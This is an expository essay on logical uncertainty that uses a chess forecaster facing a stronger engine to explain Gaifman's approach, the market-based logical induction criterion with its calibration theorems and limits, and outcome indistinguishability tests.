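The philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman developed the idea formally in "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004). He considered a reasoner who works with a limited set of sentences and can make only limited deductions about them. The reasoner's probabilities must obey the probability axioms within that set, but they need not reflect relations that the reasoner is unable to deduce.

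In the three-move position, the observer's set could contain the sentences "the agent plays this move" and "this move wins" for each move, together with "the agent wins". He knows that the agent plays exactly one move, that exactly one move wins, and that they are the same move. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for the moves and 100% for the agent's win obey the axioms within this set. The analysis that would reveal the winning move lies outside it. Gaifman's approach therefore allows the observer to hold both beliefs without first becoming a better player. It helps him somewhat in keeping them consistent, but it does not explain why 50%, 30% and 20% are better forecasts than other numbers.

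### Prices for sentences

Logical induction, a theory Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, addresses this by having the reasoner learn from the sentences whose truth he has already discovered. It treats his probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50p means a probability of 50%. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another, which settles the bets.

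A *trader* is a program that reads the prices and decides what to buy and sell. The time it takes to produce its orders for day n can grow no faster than some *polynomial* in n, such as n² or n³, so a program that needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps is too slow. A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices. It may go from buying 100 shares to selling 100 within a tiny range of prices, but its order cannot jump at a single price, so at some price in that range it does not trade.

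Under the *logical induction criterion*, no such trader can make unlimited gains while keeping its possible losses limited. These possible losses cover every outcome of the unsettled bets that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader therefore cannot count an expected win toward its holdings until the bet is settled, even if the win is inevitable.

This is a weaker version of the demand that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against a reasoner. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the full demand is implausibly strong, since a bookmaker can make a Dutch book by using a single logical fact that the reasoner does not know. The bettor who made £70 on the two-move game was such a bookmaker. Logical induction protects the reasoner only from bookmakers who can find their bets quickly. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in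 deductive reasoning*, also models fair bets between traders with limited computing power, and concludes that the odds would still be partly subjective.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. Its central step is to find prices at which a given trader would not trade. Suppose one trader buys 0.9 − p shares at a price of £p, and another sells 2(p − 0.6). At £0.70, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so their combined order is zero. Because orders change continuously with the price, either some price balances them or the price ends up at £0 or £1, where the traders can't gain by pushing it further. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader", limits what each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader can gain almost nothing.

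Foster and Vohra's forecaster had to randomise to protect himself, but logical induction can use fixed prices because its traders' orders must change continuously as prices change. The sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50p" is true only when its price is below 50p, much like the event controlled by the opponent who spoiled every forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the prices for a series of such sentences approach 50p. Each price is still wrong by about 50p, but to profit, a trader would need to distinguish prices just below 50p from those just above it with ever greater precision.

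### Two bets on the same engine

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short presentation of the theory, explains informally why the criterion produces good forecasts. If a polynomial-time method could find a pattern that the prices did not reflect, a trader could use the method to make money, so the prices must come to reflect every such pattern.

To apply this to the chess puzzle, we need an endless series of games and an engine that stays ahead of the reasoner. Deep Blue wouldn't work because its program and board have a fixed size, so a trader would eventually have time to run the whole program before placing its bets. From then on, the prices would have to approach certainty about every move. We can prevent this by making the board grow from game to game and giving the engine 2<sup>n</sup> steps to choose its move in game n. Every polynomial-time trader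 then eventually has too little time to run the engine before betting.

Suppose that each game comes down to one position with three legal moves, exactly one of which wins, and that the engine always finds it. A quick rule ranks the moves from most to least promising. Consider two families of sentences, "the engine plays the k-th ranked move in game n" and "the engine wins game n". The engine is deterministic and always finishes its calculation, so each of these sentences can eventually be proved or refuted.

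The engine plays the first listed move in 50% of the games, the second in 30% and the third in 20%. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem about *pseudorandom* sequences, which are determined but look random to anyone with limited computation. It implies that the prices for the three moves on day n approach 50p, 30p and 20p, provided that the sentences can be written out in polynomial time and no quick rule, even one that uses past prices, can select an endless series of games with different frequencies.

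A trader's profits show why the price can't stay wrong. Suppose a share in the first listed move always costs 60p. A trader with £1 can bet against the move, which amounts to buying shares at 40p that pay £1 if the engine plays something else. If the trader stakes one sixth of its money each time, a win multiplies its money by 1.25 and a loss by 5/6, so one of each multiplies it by about 1.04. After 1,000 settled bets, half of them wins, the trader has more than £700 million, and it never risked more than its original £1.

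Chess knowledge matters because of the requirement about quick selection rules. If the engine played the first listed move in 70% of the games where it was a capture and in 40% of the others, a trader that could recognise captures would profit from a constant price of 50p. Prices would have to approach 70p for captures and 40p for other moves. A reasoner who meets the criterion therefore gains resolution as well as calibration, up to what polynomial-time rules can find. But the requirement about selection rules is an assumption about the engine, and a real engine's moves might well contain patterns that are easy to compute but hard to notice.

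The belief about the result needs less. If the engine wins every game, then each sentence "the engine wins game n" is a theorem, and its price on day n approaches £1 even if nobody proves that the engine will always win. If the price kept returning to 80p, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof that the engine had won that game, collect £1, and buy another share the next time the price was 80p. The criterion rules this out, because the trader's total gain would grow without limit, by 20p each time, while it never had more than 80p at risk.

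If the engine lost 3% of its games and no quick rule could identify those games, the price would approach 97p instead, for the same reason that the move prices approach the frequencies of the moves.

The reasoner can also price the sentence "the sampling player wins game n". The sampling player draws its move in game n from the reasoner's day-n prices for the engine's moves, using a source of digits that no quick rule can predict or match to the winning moves. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on the reasoner's own prices, which the theory allows.

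| Sentence about game n | Price approaches |
|---|---|
| The engine plays the first listed move | 50p |
| The engine plays the second listed move | 30p |
| The engine plays the third listed move | 20p |
| The first listed move wins | 50p |
| The engine plays the first listed move, and that move wins | 50p |
| The engine wins | £1 |
| The sampling player wins | 38p |

The fifth row contains the information that the move prices leave out. If the engine's choice were independent of which move wins, "the engine plays the first listed move, and that move wins" would cost 0.5 × 0.5, or 25p. It costs 50p because the engine plays the first move only when that move wins. The 25p difference is the covariance for the first move in the earlier calculation. So the observer expresses his belief about the result in his probabilities for combinations of a choice and its value.

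Traders keep related prices consistent. Suppose the combination in the fifth row cost 30p and "the engine plays the first listed move" cost 50p. A trader could gain 20p by buying the combination and selling the other share, because the engine never plays a losing move and so either both shares pay or neither does. The prices for the three moves must also approach a total of £1, because the engine plays exactly one of them. If they added up to 90p, a trader could buy one share in each move and be certain of receiving £1.

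On day n, the price for the engine's win in game n is also already close to £1, even though the reasoner may be nowhere near able to work out what the engine does in that game. A trader can enforce this without waiting for a proof. If the price for a win reliably rose from 80p on the day of the game to 95p some months later, the trader could buy early and sell late, so any predictable rise has to happen in advance.

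### How well calibrated the prices are

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that their prices are calibrated, but with a qualification about how quickly results arrive. If a series contains infinitely many sentences priced between 25p and 35p, the share of those sentences that are true must keep returning to the range between 25% and 35%, or arbitrarily close to it, as the count grows. The share may drift away in between, but if it settles on a value, that value lies within the range.

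The drift is possible because a trader can't stake everything on correcting a run of bad prices while its earlier bets are unsettled. The theorem guarantees that the average error will shrink to zero and stay there only if there is *feedback*, meaning that the answer to each sentence in the series becomes available in about the time it takes to reach the next one.

An engine that stays ahead of the reasoner makes this condition very hard to meet. Suppose the reasoner learns the result of game n on day 2<sup>n</sup>. If the series begins with game 10, he learns the result on day 1,024, so the next game in the series can be game 1,024. He learns that result on day 2<sup>1,024</sup>, a number with 309 digits. The theorem guarantees calibration for series spaced like this, but not for all the games taken in order.

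The pseudorandom theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming the frequencies stay steady under every selection that can be computed quickly. The two results suit different situations. An observer of real chess has the feedback, because he sees the result of each move within minutes, but his opponent does not grow.

### What the theorems leave out

All of these guarantees concern the long run, and the theory places no limit on how long that is. By one of the theorems, a logical inductor remains one even if you change its prices on any finite number of days, however absurdly. A reasoner could price every one of Deep Blue's wins at 1p for a billion days and still satisfy the criterion, as long as his later prices were those of a logical inductor. So we can't use the theory to judge whether any particular chess player's beliefs are reasonable today.

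The trader that buys shares in the engine's wins shows how long the delay can be. If it takes until day 2<sup>n</sup> to prove the result of game n, and the trader buys its first share on day 10 and its second on day 1,024, it will have made 40p by day 2<sup>1,024</sup>, a number with 309 digits. Traders with more elaborate strategies can do better by selling shares before they are settled, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on the speed of convergence are poor.

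The prices also don't have to be coherent on any given day, although traders keep them coherent for small groups of related sentences, such as the three moves. Suppose that game n lasts n turns, with two possible moves at each. There are then 2<sup>n</sup> ways to play the whole game, too many for a polynomial-time trader to list. The trader therefore can't buy and sell the bundle of shares that would force the price of a win to agree with the single-move forecasts multiplied out over every possible game. The inconsistency that the chain rule exposes can persist in each new game. It eventually disappears from the prices for any one game, but by then the reasoner has had time to find out what the engine played.

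A reasoner can also be very confident about each game without being confident about all of them. Gaifman suggested in 1964 that a good reasoner who saw every instance of a general claim confirmed should approach certainty about the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does not do this, and they explain that no computable method can do it while also approaching coherence. If "the engine wins every game" had no proof, its price could therefore stay well below £1 for ever, even as the price for the engine's next win approached £1.

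The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches for its prices by brute force and has no way to prioritize relevant sentences, so it would spend as much computation on irrelevant theorems as on the current position. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

"Logical Induction" argues that its criterion captures something about good reasoning. The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, including calibration, approximate coherence and trust in one's own later judgement. Its algorithm was designed for only two of them, that a computer can run it and that no quick strategy can exploit it. Ten others followed, which is impressive, although several of the ten hold only in the limit. Before 2016, Hacking and Gaifman had shown only that the observer in the chess puzzle was permitted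 to hold both of his beliefs. The new theory proves that one computable method can arrive at both and hold them together without giving a quick bettor an unlimited profit.

### Forecasts that a quick test cannot refute

Another approach judges forecasts by whether anyone can tell outcomes generated from them apart from real outcomes. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues (2020) borrow this idea from cryptography, where a generator of random-looking digits is good enough if no efficient program can distinguish its output from true randomness. They apply it to forecasts about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years.

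*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives the simplest version of the definition. We draw an individual x from a population and show it to a test d together with a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is either the real one, or one drawn at random using the forecast for x. The test then accepts or rejects the pair. The forecasts are *outcome indistinguishable*, for a chosen class of tests and a chosen margin ε, if for every test in the class

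|P(d accepts x with the real outcome) − P(d accepts x with the drawn outcome)| ≤ ε.

In chess, x is a position and the outcome is a move instead of a yes or no. The real outcome is Deep Blue's move, and the drawn outcome is the sampling player's. Under the definition, the question is then whether a test can tell Deep Blue from the sampling player, and the answer depends on what information the test can use and how much computation it is allowed.

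One such test checks calibration. It takes a position, a move and the observer's forecast for that move, and accepts if the forecast was 5%. It accepts Deep Blue's moves and the sampling player's moves equally often if Deep Blue plays 5% of the moves to which the observer gave 5%. The uniform forecast is perfectly calibrated by this test, as it is in every pooled count.

Another test is to play the game to the end and accept if the opponent won. This takes very little computation, since anybody who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. Suppose the observer gives Deep Blue a 95% chance of beating him and the sampling player 5%. If he is right, the test accepts 95% of Deep Blue's games and 5% of the sampling player's. That difference of 0.9 is large enough that a few games would reveal which opponent was which. The weak observer's forecasts are therefore calibrated, but this test easily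 refutes them.

This test takes a whole game as input, and each position in the game depends on the earlier moves. In the basic definition, the test takes a single individual as input. Extensions allow several, but the performance difference lemma gives the same result from one position and one move.

One test takes a position from one of Deep Blue's games and a move chosen there by either Deep Blue or the sampling player. The sampling player then finishes the game, and the test accepts the move if the sampling player wins. If Deep Blue makes 45 moves, the gap of 0.9 averages 0.02 per move, so the test accepts Deep Blue's moves two percentage points more often on average than the sampling player's. Cryptographers use a similar argument to turn a test of a long string of digits into a test of one digit.

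A margin smaller than 0.02 would therefore rule out the observer's forecasts. If forecasts pass the playout test with margin ε, the sampling player's chance of winning is at most 45ε below Deep Blue's. A margin of 0.001 would limit the gap to 4.5 percentage points. An observer who met this standard would have to expect nearly the same result from both opponents, however little else he knew about chess.

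Detecting the difference from single moves takes many more observations than detecting it from whole games. Seeing a gap of 0.02 clearly takes roughly 5,000 playouts for each player. But the test requires only the forecasts and enough time, so the observer could in principle run it on himself.

The playouts soon reach positions that have never arisen, so the test also requires the forecasts the observer would make there, and a record of his past forecasts is not enough. Dwork and colleagues arrange their definitions in a hierarchy according to how much access the tests have to the forecaster. At one level, *oracle access*, a test can obtain the forecast for any case. They prove that the stricter levels can be harder to satisfy, and they argue on these grounds that auditors of risk-prediction programs should be able to query the program itself instead of receiving only its old predictions.

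The chess observer's difficulty is how much computation he needs to pass the playout test. He can use playouts to correct his forecasts, but the new forecasts define a new sampling player, which must be tested again. If each position has 20 legal moves and he plays out each one once, with the agent making 40 more moves in each playout, he needs 800 old forecasts to produce one new one. If he has to repeat the correction, each forecast takes 800², or 640,000, of the original ones.

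Logical induction does not force him to remove the gap, because its traders are too slow to run the test exactly. To play a game out with the reasoner's own forecasts, a trader would have to calculate prices in positions that never arose. The algorithm that sets those prices takes far longer than the polynomial time a trader has. The trader can use a quicker imitation of the forecasts instead, and if playouts with the imitation help to predict the engine's moves, the prices eventually reflect that information. The remaining gap is the part of the engine's skill that no quick playout can detect.

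Under logical induction, the chess observer can give the engine's moves their long-run frequencies and its win almost 100% in the growing series of games, because nobody with comparable resources can profit from the difference between these beliefs. Under outcome indistinguishability, the same move forecasts fail once the tests include a full playout, because a player who samples moves from them loses. Outcome indistinguishability has the advantage of applying to a finite number of games with a stated margin of error, while logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run. But it tests only the move forecasts, so an observer who knew that his had failed the playout test could still be right about who would win.
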